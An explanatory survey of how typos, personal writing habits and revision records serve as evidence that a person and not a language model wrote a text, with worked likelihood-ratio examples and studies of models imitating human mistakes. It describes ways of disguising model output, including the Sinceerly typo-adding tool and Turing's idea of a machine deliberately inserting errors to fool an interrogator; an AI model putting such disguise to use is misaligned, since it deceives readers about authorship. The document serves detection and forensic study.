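# Mistakes, personal style and revision records as evidence that a person wrote a text

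## What the question is and how evidence of authorship works

Authorship attribution means working out who produced a text, using the text itself and any surviving evidence of how it was written. Traditionally it meant choosing between people, such as deciding whether Shakespeare or somebody else wrote a scene, or whether a suspect wrote a ransom note. Since chat models such as ChatGPT came into general use, teachers, editors and employers have mostly wanted to know whether a text came from a person or from a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word.

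Many readers take a typo as proof that a person wrote a text. They reason that chat models spell well, so a human must have typed an email containing "greatful". This reasoning is fairly new. Hindi (2026) recounts in *Does a typo prove you're human?* that earlier research by Nicole Ellison, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Michigan, found that people took typos as a bad sign, especially in online dating. By September 2026, Hollandbeck (2026) was describing in *Contrariwise* people who added typos on purpose to prove that no machine was involved.

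The inference from a typo to a human author depends on several conditions. Models must rarely produce typos, and people must make them often enough that finding one is unsurprising. Nobody can have planted the typo, asked a model for it or used a tool that adds it. The typo must also come from whoever chose the words, because a person who retypes a model's essay will add typos of their own. The claim that "a person wrote this" must also have a definite meaning, which it often lacks.

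### What "a person wrote it" can mean

A person may write a text unaided, or write it and then use a spelling checker or chat model to remove the mistakes without changing the argument. They may also ask a model for a draft and edit it, or paste in or retype the model's output unchanged. Typos are a poor guide to which of these happened, because a person's own essay has none once it is corrected, and a model's text may gain several when someone retypes it. Researchers who study typing distinguish composition, making up a text while typing it, from transcription, copying out a text that already exists. This distinction matters a good deal when keystrokes are used as evidence.

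Several research groups have tried to sort the mixed cases. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, use four classes of text: written by a person alone, polished on the surface by a model, reworked by a model in structure and expression but with the facts kept, and written by a model from little more than a topic. The overview in *MixDetect* (2026) lists several schemes with three classes (human, machine and mixed) and one with four classes based on who created the text and who edited it.

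Separating a text's content from its wording is more useful to an examiner. *D2C-Routing* (2026) adopts a scheme that classifies a text by whether a human or a machine supplied the ideas and which of them supplied the expression, giving four combinations. Machine content in human wording is the awkward combination. A student who gets an argument from a chat model and writes it up in their own sentences will leave real mistakes and habits of style on the page. An examiner can correctly conclude from these that the student wrote the sentences, but not where the argument came from.

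There is no agreed line between human-written and machine-generated text. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical and scientific papers, currently counts AI-polished text as human-written in its public demonstration. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) collects definitions from the research literature, including one from 2023 that covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine". An essay that a student wrote alone and then ran through a chat model for grammar is therefore human-written under SnapJudge's convention and machine-generated under the 2023 definition, without any error in measurement. Anyone who asks whether a student "used AI" needs to say which uses the rule forbids.

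The finished text does not reliably show how it was written. Zhao and colleagues took 1,403 human documents (news articles, introductions to computer science papers and five-sentence stories) and had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 alter them to different degrees. They labelled each result by how they had made it, regardless of how it looked. Counting the characters changed from the original, with a separate cut-off for each collection and model, correctly classified at least 90% of the lightly polished texts and at least 91% of the heavily reworked ones. But that test needs the original, which a teacher with a finished essay seldom has. Zhao and colleagues argue that the degree of AI involvement is a property of the writing process and can't be read directly off a detector's output. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (2026) took human documents through nine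 successive versions with increasing amounts of AI editing. The middle versions were often harder to detect than either the human original or the heavily edited final version.

### The traces a writer leaves

Three kinds of evidence can bear on these questions. A mistake is a departure from correct or intended writing, such as a typo, a wrong word, faulty grammar or a factual slip. In *Who Wrote This?*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) attribute mistakes partly to limited working memory, which has to organise ideas, build sentences and retrieve rules all at once, and partly to the brain's tendency to put meaning and flow ahead of individual letters. Distraction and interference from a writer's other languages cause more mistakes.

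An idiolect is the set of language habits that marks one person. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, include word choice, fixed expressions, punctuation, grammatical style and misspellings, so mistakes can be part of a personal style. Typing "teh" once is a slip anyone might make, but writing "definately" in every email for ten years is a habit that points to a particular person. Habits also vary with the kind of text. Dentella and colleagues found a clear difference in style between human college essays and human Wikipedia entries, and a much smaller one between ChatGPT-3.5's essays and entries.

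A revision record shows how a text was written, in detail ranging from a few saved versions to individual keystrokes. It provides evidence about the writing process, which the finished text preserves poorly. Its obvious weakness is transcription, since someone copying out a model's essay also produces a log full of typing.

### Why chat models write cleanly

People have noticed that language models make fewer writing mistakes than humans do, and this was true of the models that researchers have measured. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o correct the grammar of texts by people and by four models released between 2022 and 2024. It typically made 10 to 30 corrections to each human text and 0 to 10 to each model text, often close to none. Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, asked people and GPT-4 for relationship advice and found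 0.81 spelling mistakes per 100 words in the people's advice and 0.15 in the model's.

A model doesn't start out this way. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people and full of their mistakes. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes base models as reproducing the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, so a base model given a sloppy forum post will tend to continue it sloppily.

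Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developers first train it on example answers to instructions. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these. Then people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. This process can discourage typos without a rule against them, because paid annotators presumably check their spelling, and few people ranking two otherwise equal answers will prefer the one containing "recieve".

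That last point is an inference, but the scoring models do respond to surface form. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for wordy ones, and links such biases to the scoring models' training data. Post-training also changes punctuation habits. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics by the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base version used 0.49 em dashes per thousand words and the post-trained version used none, while an OpenAI model in the same study used 14.03. The base version's rate amounts to about four dashes in total, so the drop to zero is weak evidence by itself, but the gap between the two companies' assistants is hard to attribute to chance.

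The widest test of the general effect concerns behaviour, not spelling. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models predicted them better than their post-trained counterparts in almost every comparison. The average loss was small, but it grew over successive generations of the Qwen family, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Further training can evidently reverse some of this loss. In the same study, Centaur, a model further trained on human responses from such experiments, predicted people better than it had before that training, even on tasks it had not seen.

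Language models therefore write clean prose because developers trained them to, not because the technology requires it. Instructions don't always override this training. When Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4 to write so that readers would think it was a person, without asking for mistakes, it replaced "dear friend" with "hey" and started using "lol" and "haha", but its spelling mistakes fell to 0.09 per 100 words. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that run against a model's training, includes a request to rewrite a passage with specific faults, and the model added only some of them. Base models may also be starting to write cleaner prose. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses the older OpenAI model davinci-002 as a relatively uncontaminated base model, because nobody can rule out that later ones learned partly from other models' output.

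The idea that a machine might make mistakes on purpose is much older than any of these systems. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to tell which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could set some sums and identify the machine by its accuracy. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The passage is about arithmetic and doesn't mention spelling or typing, so quoting it as advice about typos is a stretch. In Turing's sample dialogue, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, when the right answer is 105721. The magazine IEEE Spectrum reads this error as a deliberate joke, which is plausible,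 though Turing presents the sum without comment. The magazine extends the idea to language with the example of Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old with English as a second language so that judges would forgive its grammar.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

If people and models can both produce typos and can both produce clean text, the useful question is how much more often one does it than the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a person wrote the text than if a model did:

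likelihood ratio = P(evidence | a person wrote it) ÷ P(evidence | a model wrote it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 in 100 human essays of a certain kind contain a typo and 5 in 100 model essays do. Finding a typo gives a ratio of 40 ÷ 5 = 8 in favour of a person. Finding none gives a ratio of 60 ÷ 95, or about 0.63, which slightly favours a model. The presence of a sign can therefore be much more informative than its absence. Kleinberg and colleagues use a related measure called the Bayes factor and follow a convention that counts values from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and values from 10 to 30 as strong.

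The ratio says how far to move from wherever one started. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are the odds that a person wrote the text before anyone looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The starting point depends on the base rate, the share of texts in the relevant pile that a model wrote. If models wrote 20 of every 100 essays, the prior odds are 4 to 1 on a person, and a typo with a ratio of 8 raises them to 32 to 1. If models wrote 80 of every 100, the same typo takes the odds from 1 to 4 against up to only 2 to 1 on.

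To use the formula, the examiner also has to specify the alternative explanation. A typo may well deserve a ratio of 8 if the alternative is that somebody pasted in a model's text. If the alternative is that somebody retyped that text, typos could be about as common under either account, and the ratio would drop towards 1, which means no evidence.

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a test wrongly calls machine-written. If software flags 3 of 200 essays that people wrote, its false-positive rate is 1.5%. This differs from the chance that a flagged essay was written by a person, which also depends on the base rate. The false-positive rate can't be calculated from accuracy alone. Geng and Poibeau note that a test with 85% accuracy gets 15% of its verdicts wrong, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were about human-written texts. They also cite a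 2023 study in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a test ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Kleinberg and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69 for the rate of spelling mistakes in the relationship advice. This means that a random human text will have a higher rate than a random GPT-4 text about 69 times in 100, with ties counting as half. A measure of how common the words were separated the two kinds of text much better, with an AUC of 0.96.

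Wu and colleagues report an average of 0.986 for a test that also relies on mistakes. Two differences help explain why this is higher than 0.69. Their texts were longer, at least 300 words against a minimum of 500 characters for the human advice, which left more room for mistakes. The methods also differed: Kleinberg and colleagues ran an ordinary spelling checker, while Wu and colleagues had a language model correct each text and scored how little it changed. Wu and colleagues say such a model tends to "correct" human phrasing that is merely informal or unusual, so the higher figure covers style as well as mistakes.

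The lower figure better reflects the situation of a reader who spots a typo in a short message. Across the 2,506 texts that Kleinberg and colleagues analysed, chance cannot explain the gap between people and GPT-4. But the people averaged less than one spelling mistake per 100 words, so many of their short texts must have had none. A reader who sorted the texts by typos alone would have attributed those to GPT-4.

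## Reading the mistakes in a text

An examiner should sort the mistakes in a text by cause before counting them, because some causes apply to people and hardly at all to models. "Wrok" for "work" comes from typing too fast, "definately" from a wrong belief about spelling, and "two tons" for "20,000 tons" from a dropped character or a misread note. A count that treats all of these alike loses most of what they can show. The examiner should then check whether the mistakes fit the rest of the prose, and estimate how often they would appear in model-written texts of the same kind, including texts that somebody has roughened on purpose.

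### Sorting the mistakes by cause

| Kind of mistake | Example | Does a spellchecker catch it? | Do chat models make it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger slip | "wrok" for "work" | Yes, unless the slip makes another word | Rarely |
| Sound-based misspelling | "thees" for "this" | Usually, but not "there" for "their" | Rarely |
| Wrong real word | "bet" for "best" | No | Probably rarely |
| Lost agreement | "the list of names are" | No, though a grammar checker may | Possibly, in difficult sentences |
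| Transfer from a first language | "depend of" for "depend on" | Mostly not | Rarely |
| Factual slip | "two tons" for "20,000 tons" | No | They get facts wrong, but seldom in this way |

The last column is the least certain, because researchers have mostly counted models' total mistakes, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with spelling, and have rarely sorted them by cause.

Finger slips happen when a writer knows the spelling but misses a letter, adds one, hits a neighbouring key or swaps two letters. A chat model has no keyboard and builds its text from ready-made chunks of letters, so any typo it produces unprompted must come from patterns in its training text. Slips are also the easiest mistakes to remove. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, was asked to correct typos that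 researchers had planted in 15 customer-service emails. The model removed almost all of them without changing the wording, including all 25 in one 172-word email.

Models make something like a slip when they write out long structures. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles, GPT-5.2 got three cells of an answer wrong in no particular pattern, and Gemini 3 Pro shifted the upper part of one shape sideways by one cell. *ARCANA* compares these errors to people's accidental clicks and off-by-one mistakes, but only as a hypothesis, and grids are very different from ordinary writing such as emails.

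Plenty of human writing contains no slips. *"Dialogue" vs "Dialog" in NLP and AI research* (2025) used a GPT model to look for misspellings in computer science papers on dialogue, and estimated that about 10% had one in the title or abstract. Mistakes are more common in peer reviews. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) used a Gemini model to count typos and other obvious mistakes in reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The rate fell from 7.79 per 1,000 words in 2017 to 5.54 in 2024, and the share of reviews with no mistakes rose from 31.4% to 37.8% between 2023 and 2024. The paper calls this "very soft evidence" that reviewers had started using language models. That seems right, since better spellcheckers would have the same effect and the decline began years before ChatGPT. A lack of mistakes is therefore almost no evidence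 that a model wrote an abstract, and not much stronger evidence that one wrote a review.

Writers make sound-based misspellings when they know how a word sounds but guess at its letters. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) treats these separately from random typos and gives "Tranzlate thees" as an example. Unlike a random typo, a sound-based misspelling should recur whenever the writer uses the word. A spellchecker flags "thees" but accepts "there" for "their" because "there" is also a word.

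Wrong real words can arise when a slip happens to spell another word, or when autocorrect or a hasty click replaces a misspelling with the wrong suggestion. In Fast Company's *This 'anti-Grammarly' AI tool adds typos to your emails on purpose*, a writer with dyslexia mentions signing emails "bet" instead of "best" and writing "felt" for "left", mistakes that a dictionary check would pass. The problem is also well documented in Japanese, where people type the sound of a word and software offers characters that match it. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) found 23 wrong choices of this kind among 234 corrections in the newspaper Nikkei, including one that gave a manager called Honda the characters of a different Honda. Someone who writes with a spellchecker on will tend to leave this kind of mistake and few others, so a text with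 two or three wrong real words and no misspellings like "teh" looks quite ordinary for a person.

Lost agreement occurs when a writer loses track of the subject. In "the list of names are on the desk", the verb agrees with the nearby "names" instead of "list". Linguists call this agreement attraction, and language models show a version of it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models struggle with agreement in complex structures that people also find hard. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) examined the probability models assign to each verb form when a phrase such as "of names" separates subject and verb. After a singular subject, a plural noun in between made the wrong verb 2.4 bits less unexpected, or roughly five times as probable. The wrong verb may still be very unlikely, and these probabilities don't show how often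 the mistake appears in finished essays. But because models share the tendency, lost agreement is weaker evidence of a human writer than it looks.

Transfer happens when a writer carries over the rules of another language. Russian has no articles, so a Russian speaker may write "I bought car", and a Spanish speaker may write "depend of" because the Spanish verb takes "de". *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) reports that article, preposition, verb and spelling mistakes make up 37 to 43% of the corrections in three collections of learners' English. Mistakes typically affect 10 to 20% of the words in such collections. Not all of these mistakes come from transfer, since a learner from anywhere can misspell "receive". A chat model writes standard English by default, so a steady pattern of missing articles suggests that a learner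 chose the words, or that somebody asked a model to write like a learner.

### Factual slips and fabrications

People and models both get facts wrong, so a false statement alone identifies neither. The kind of error may be more helpful. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted the Nikkei's published corrections from 2020 to 2023 into eleven categories. The largest was wrong names of people, places and organisations, with 57 cases. The others included 29 wrong numbers with the right number of digits, 24 wrong dates, the 23 sound-alike characters, 15 numbers with the wrong number of digits, and 11 wrong units or periods, such as "per barrel" for "per gallon".

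They then looked for the same categories in 620 false answers by language models. Sound-alike characters, wrong digit counts and wrong units accounted for 49 of the 234 newspaper corrections, or 21%, but for only one of the 620 model answers. The models tended to replace a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another, or a number with another of the same length. This difference makes sense, because a tired reporter can easily drop the one character that separates "20,000 tons" from "two tons" in Japanese, while a model that lacks the right figure produces a plausible one.

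The comparison is too uneven to yield a likelihood ratio. It compares newspaper articles with answers to questions, and 375 of the 620 false answers came from a 2023 benchmark built by inducing models to fabricate. Corrections also cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Still, a plausible but wrong name or date should count for very little either way, while a misplaced decimal point or a swapped unit is some evidence that a person wrote the text.

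Factual slips also survive correction better than typos do. Iwamoto and colleagues planted slips of these kinds in news text and asked models to find them without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 scored 52% on F1, a measure that combines the share of wrong words a system flags with the share of its flags that are right. So an essay that a person wrote and a chat model polished may have perfect spelling and still contain the person's slip about barrels and gallons. Unlike a spelling mistake, such a slip is evidence of who supplied the content, though it isn't conclusive, because someone who retypes a model's figures can also drop a zero.

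### Whether the mistakes fit the prose

People who spell badly often have other weaknesses as writers that show in their sentence structure, so an imitator has to reproduce both the misspellings and the sentence structure. In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) tested whether language models can do this with school essays. They used a public collection of essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10, which human raters had scored overall and for qualities such as content, organisation, word choice, and spelling and grammar. They gave a model the essay question and a set of target scores, and it had to write an essay that would earn those scores.

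The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with descriptions of strong and weak writing. They also trained two small Qwen models on real essays and their scores, then trained them further by rewarding essays that an automatic scorer rated close to the target. To study the weakest writing, they compared 247 essays from each source with overall scores in the bottom third of the range. They counted the mistakes with LanguageTool, an open-source checker.

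| | Real weak essays | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | Small model trained on essays | Small model after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Grammar mistakes per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Capitalisation mistakes per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |
| Depth of sentence structure | 5.34 | 2.57 | 8.09 | 5.48 |
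| Variety of vocabulary (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Claude made grammar mistakes at about the same rate as the pupils but made too many mistakes of other kinds. It made a capitalisation mistake about once every eight words, against once every 150 in the pupils' essays, and its sentences had half as many clauses. A writer who used eight-word sentences and no capitals would make mistakes at that rate, so Claude may have left the capitals out of whole essays. Do and colleagues call this "superficial corruption". The pupils wrote long sentences, probably because weak writers string clauses together with "and" and "because" and leave out full stops.

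The trained models, by contrast, made far too few mistakes. They came much closer to the pupils' number of clauses, and after further training they nearly matched the depth of the pupils' sentences. One sample essay aimed at the lowest score consists of two correctly spelled sentences, totaling 33 words, about an author who is happy and likes his home. The automatic scorer gave it the intended 1 out of 4. The essay is weak because it has almost no content, but a real pupil at that level would probably have misspelled a word or two as well.

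The first trained model made 84% fewer grammar mistakes than real pupils when imitating weak essays, but only 5% fewer when imitating strong ones. Skilled writers also make few mistakes, so comparing mistakes with sentence structure is most useful on weak writing.

Prompting controlled the content of the models' writing better than its form. Do and colleagues measured agreement between the scores they asked for and those the automatic scorer gave, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With its best prompt, Claude reached 0.695 on content qualities but only 0.458 on form qualities. Agreement was lowest for spelling and grammar under every prompt. The researchers suspect that post-training is responsible.

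The study has limits as a guide to spotting fakes. It covers school essays on eight questions, and its results may not hold for adults' emails or reports. Nobody in the study was trying to deceive a reader, and someone who was would have reason to fix the text's obvious oddities. The Claude figures in the table also come from a prompt without sample essays. When the researchers added five real essays to the prompt, Claude's agreement score for spelling and grammar rose from 0.310 to 0.425. Most importantly, the table gives averages over hundreds of essays. It doesn't show how often a real pupil produces a profile like Claude's, so it gives no false-positive rate for judging a single essay.

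Both odd profiles also have innocent explanations. Someone who types on a phone may skip every capital and write in short bursts, which would be strange in a school essay but normal in a message to a friend. A weak writer who uses a spellchecker will produce long, loose sentences with clean spelling, as the trained models did. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look at other evidence, such as drafts.

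The causes of the mistakes suggest other comparisons, which SWIM didn't test. A learner who leaves out articles can be expected to do so in most paragraphs, not just the first. Misspelled short words next to correctly spelled long ones suggest hurried typing and count against a claim that the writer can't spell. If a writer misspells one word in three different ways, a wrong belief about its spelling is an unlikely cause.

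### Training a model on real mistakes

SWIM's trained models spell cleanly, but models trained differently may make mistakes more as people do. In *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, Nguyen (2026) trained a small model on essays by learners of English, with each mistake labelled, to produce training data for software that marks essays. The model's essays had a broadly similar mix of mistakes to real learners' essays. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two mixes, which is 0 when they are identical, was mostly below 0.25, and for one collection of exam scripts it was mostly below 0.10.

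The model still made too few mistakes at most levels. In samples of 30 essays from each of three collections, seven essays in one and two in another had no labelled mistakes. The shortage tended to be smaller when the model imitated more proficient writers, and it almost disappeared at the highest level in one collection. Models have imitated mistakes more successfully in programming. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Warschauer, 2026) reports that experts in a blinded study found the models' mistakes functionally indistinguishable from students' own. That result may not carry over to essays, because code leaves less room for a mismatch between the mistakes and the surrounding style.

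All this concerns learners in general, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, tried to imitate particular ones to build simulated students for training AI tutors. Their English test covered 15 learners who had each written between 84 and 141 essays for an online school. One learner's record listed 37 spelling mistakes, 30 wrong word choices, 28 unnecessary words, 23 missing words and 17 article mistakes. The researchers trained a small model on the work of 200 learners, then trained a separate version for each of the 15 on that person's earlier essays. Each version wrote on the topics of 26 later essays, and the researchers compared its mistakes with the learner's real ones.

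The comparison used rates. If *a* is the number of mistakes per 100 words in the learner's essay and *b* the number in the model's, then

similarity = 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ max(*a*, *b*)

Half of the final score compared the model's overall rate of mistakes with the learner's. If the learner made 6 mistakes per 100 words and the model made 3, the model would score 0.5 on that half. The other half was the average similarity across seven types of mistake, such as misspellings, grammar and spacing. The individually trained models averaged 0.562, compared with 0.513 for the same small model without that training and 0.514 for GPT-5.4 working from a description of each learner.

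Training on a person's own past mistakes therefore helped, but only by about 0.05. Part of the score is also easy to earn, because a type of mistake that appears in neither essay counts as a perfect match. More importantly for authorship, the score ignores which words are wrong. If a learner keeps writing "beleive" and the model writes "recieve" just as often, the two match perfectly. So StudentSim doesn't show that a model can forge the habitual misspellings that are part of someone's style. The 15 learners were also unusually well documented, since the median learner in the collection had written only three essays.

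### Sinceerly, a tool that adds typos

Adding an ordinary typo to an email takes no research. In April 2026 Ben Horwitz, a student at Harvard Business School, released a browser extension called Sinceerly, which makes AI-written emails look more human. ISPR's *Sinceerly uses AI to make your AI-generated emails seem more human* (2026) presents it as a response to recipients who dismiss flawless emails as a machine's work. Horwitz called it "the anti-Grammarly", after the writing checker. Fast Company reports that he built it in about a month between classes, with help from Claude and ChatGPT, and charged $4.99 a month after three free emails.

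Users choose between three settings. "Subtle" shortens the text a little, "human" adds slang and abbreviations, and "CEO" cuts an email down to a few curt fragments. Fast Company's example of the CEO setting ends with "quick call this week? lmk" and a note that the sender used an iPhone. The example has missing capitals, clipped sentences and an abbreviation, but no misspellings. It also has hardly any sentence structure to compare with the mistakes, so the check that exposed Claude's imitation of weak pupils would be little use here.

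Horwitz meant the project partly as satire and told Fast Company that he wants people to be able to tell AI writing from human writing. He tested it by emailing the chief executives of five Fortune 500 companies. Four replied, each in fewer than ten words. Two replies contained typos, and one called him Larry. He admits that the test wasn't rigorous, and without unaltered emails for comparison, it can't show that the changes helped. In *New Browser Plugin Adds Typos to Your AI-Generated Emails*, Tangermann found the software largely unusable soon after the first press coverage because of an error message.

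This product matters to an examiner because one student with two chatbots could build it in a month, and it supplies the mistakes that many readers take as a sign of a human writer. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) describes software that imitates typos more carefully. Human judges in seven languages found its typos more natural than those of a simpler method.

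### How imitation weakens the signal

A small amount of imitation does a surprising amount of damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of emails by people and 3% of emails by models contain a typo. A typo then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 3 = 20 in favour of a person, which is strong evidence. Now suppose that a share *t* of model emails passes through a tool that always leaves at least one typo. The proportion of model emails with a typo becomes

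P(typo | model) = *t* + (1 − *t*) × 0.03

The first term covers the roughened emails and the second covers the rest, 3% of which still contain a typo. With *t* at 10%, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.127, and the ratio drops to 0.60 ÷ 0.127, or about 4.7. The last column of the table gives the chance that an email with a typo came from a person, if people and models write equal numbers of emails.

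| Model emails put through the tool | Model emails with a typo | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a person wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 20 | 95% |
| 3% | 5.9% | 10.2 | 91% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 4.7 | 83% |
| 40% | 41.8% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 60% | 61.2% | 0.98 | 50% |

The first few users of such a tool weaken the evidence most. When only 3 in 100 model emails go through it, the ratio halves, because typos are otherwise so rare in model emails. At 40%, a typo is nearly worthless as evidence, and above about 59% it becomes evidence that a model wrote the email. An examiner rarely knows *t*, the share of model emails put through the tool, and it probably varies with the setting. For example, a job applicant has more reason to disguise a model's email than someone confirming a dentist's appointment.

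The same calculation applies separately to each kind of mistake. A tool that adds typos and removes capitals will quickly weaken those two signs, but it doesn't change the ratio for a wrong unit or a consistent pattern of missing articles. Those mistakes take more thought to imitate, so they should remain useful as evidence for longer, although nobody can give exact ratios for them yet.

Correcting human writing also makes typos weaker evidence of a human author. If half of the people in the example ran their emails through software that removed every typo, only 30% of human emails would contain one. With 10% of model emails roughened, the ratio would then be 30 ÷ 12.7, or about 2.4. Typos are weaker evidence to begin with in tidier kinds of writing. An estimated 10% of one set of computer science papers had a misspelling in the title or abstract, which gives a ratio of only 3.3 if the invented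 3% for models still applies. If authors roughened one model-written abstract in ten, the ratio would fall to about 0.8, and a misspelling would count slightly against a human author.

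## Comparing the text with the person's other writing

Mistakes can suggest that a person chose the words of a text, but they seldom show which person. An examiner who has other writing by the supposed author can check whether the disputed text fits their habits. Teachers do this informally when they feel an essay doesn't sound like the student who handed it in. Forensic linguists, who analyse language for courts and the police, measure these habits and test how often their measurements give the right answer.

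### Idiolect and the idea of a linguistic fingerprint

A person's language habits, or idiolect, have helped investigators in several murder cases where the killer wrote in the victim's name. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world and then emailed her family and friends as Debbie for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and used them too, but the linguists on the case found that his had a different grammatical function from hers.

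People often call an idiolect a linguistic fingerprint, which overstates how consistent and distinctive it is. Dentella and colleagues use the phrase more cautiously than most, writing that every human "is thought to have" one. Unlike a fingerprint, a person's writing changes with the reader. The same person may write "hey guys!" to friends and much more formally to a judge. People also share habits with others of their age, region and profession. To prove an idiolect unique, a linguist would have to rule out a match among all other writers of the language, and no collection of texts is large enough for that.

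Style carries a lot of information about authorship, but a program that used it to pick the author of a text from a list was wrong more often than right. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) trained the program on measures of vocabulary and grammar. It was right 46% of the time with 50 journalists, 43% with 150 writers of office emails, 36% with 100 forum users and 34% with 100 bloggers. Random guessing would have been right at most 2% of the time.

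Authorship verification compares the style of two texts to test whether one person wrote both. It can work even if no one's way of writing is unique, as long as two texts by the same person are usually more alike than two texts by different people, and the examiner knows how often this pattern fails.

### The steps of authorship verification

The examiner first collects samples that the person certainly wrote, in the same genre as the disputed text and preferably on several topics. One old email isn't enough. Zeng and Nini's test on tweets used 2,000 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) of known writing for each author and 500 tokens of disputed writing.

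The next step is to choose which features to compare. The classic choice is function words such as "the", "of" and "not". They are frequent enough to count in a short essay, and they depend more on grammar than on topic, so a student needs them whatever the essay is about. Dentella and colleagues listed the most frequent words in their collection and kept the top 27, all of them function words that occurred at least twice per 1,000 words. Words like "life", which depend on the topic, began to appear further down the list.

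Another option is to compare character sequences. Zeng and Nini used a method called n-gram tracing to compare strings of nine characters, the length of "as far as". Such strings can capture stock phrases, word endings and punctuation, but they also reflect the topic. Zeng and Nini therefore first replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their word class, so that two essays about blenders wouldn't match merely because both contain "blender".

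The newest option is a trained style embedding, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its style. LUAR, which most of the studies here use, produces 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on posts from the forum site Reddit so that texts by the same user would get similar numbers. LUAR can be very accurate, but nobody can say what any one number stands for. An examiner can show a student that an essay uses "which" four times as often as usual, but can't explain a LUAR result in that way.

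With any of these features, each text becomes a list of numbers, and the examiner measures how far apart two lists are. A common measure is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here **a** · **b** means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squares in list **a**. Suppose text A contains "not" 3 times and "which" 4 times per 1,000 words, and text B contains "not" 4 times and "which" 3 times. Then **a** · **b** is 12 + 12 = 24, |**a**| and |**b**| are both 5, and the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A third text that contains "not" 5 times per 1,000 words and never contains "which" would be at a distance of 1 − 15/25 = 0.40 from text A. Real comparisons use the same arithmetic with dozens or hundreds of features.

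The distance between two texts can't be interpreted by itself, so the examiner also measures many pairs of texts whose authors are known, some by the same person and some by different people, and looks for the cut-off that best separates the two groups. These pairs should resemble the disputed case in genre and length.

### A worked example with product reviews

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) followed these steps with Amazon reviews of about 700 words each. They started with 2,144 people who had each written at least six reviews. No one had reviewed two products in the same category, so a shared topic couldn't make one person's reviews look alike. They measured 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same author and 2,144 pairs by different authors, and repeated this ten times with fresh pairs. They tried six style embeddings and kept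 the best, a version of LUAR.

The average distance was 0.197 for same-author pairs and 0.371 for different-author pairs. With the best cut-off, 0.265, a disputed review at a distance of 0.22 from a known one would count as the same person's work, and one at 0.30 as somebody else's.

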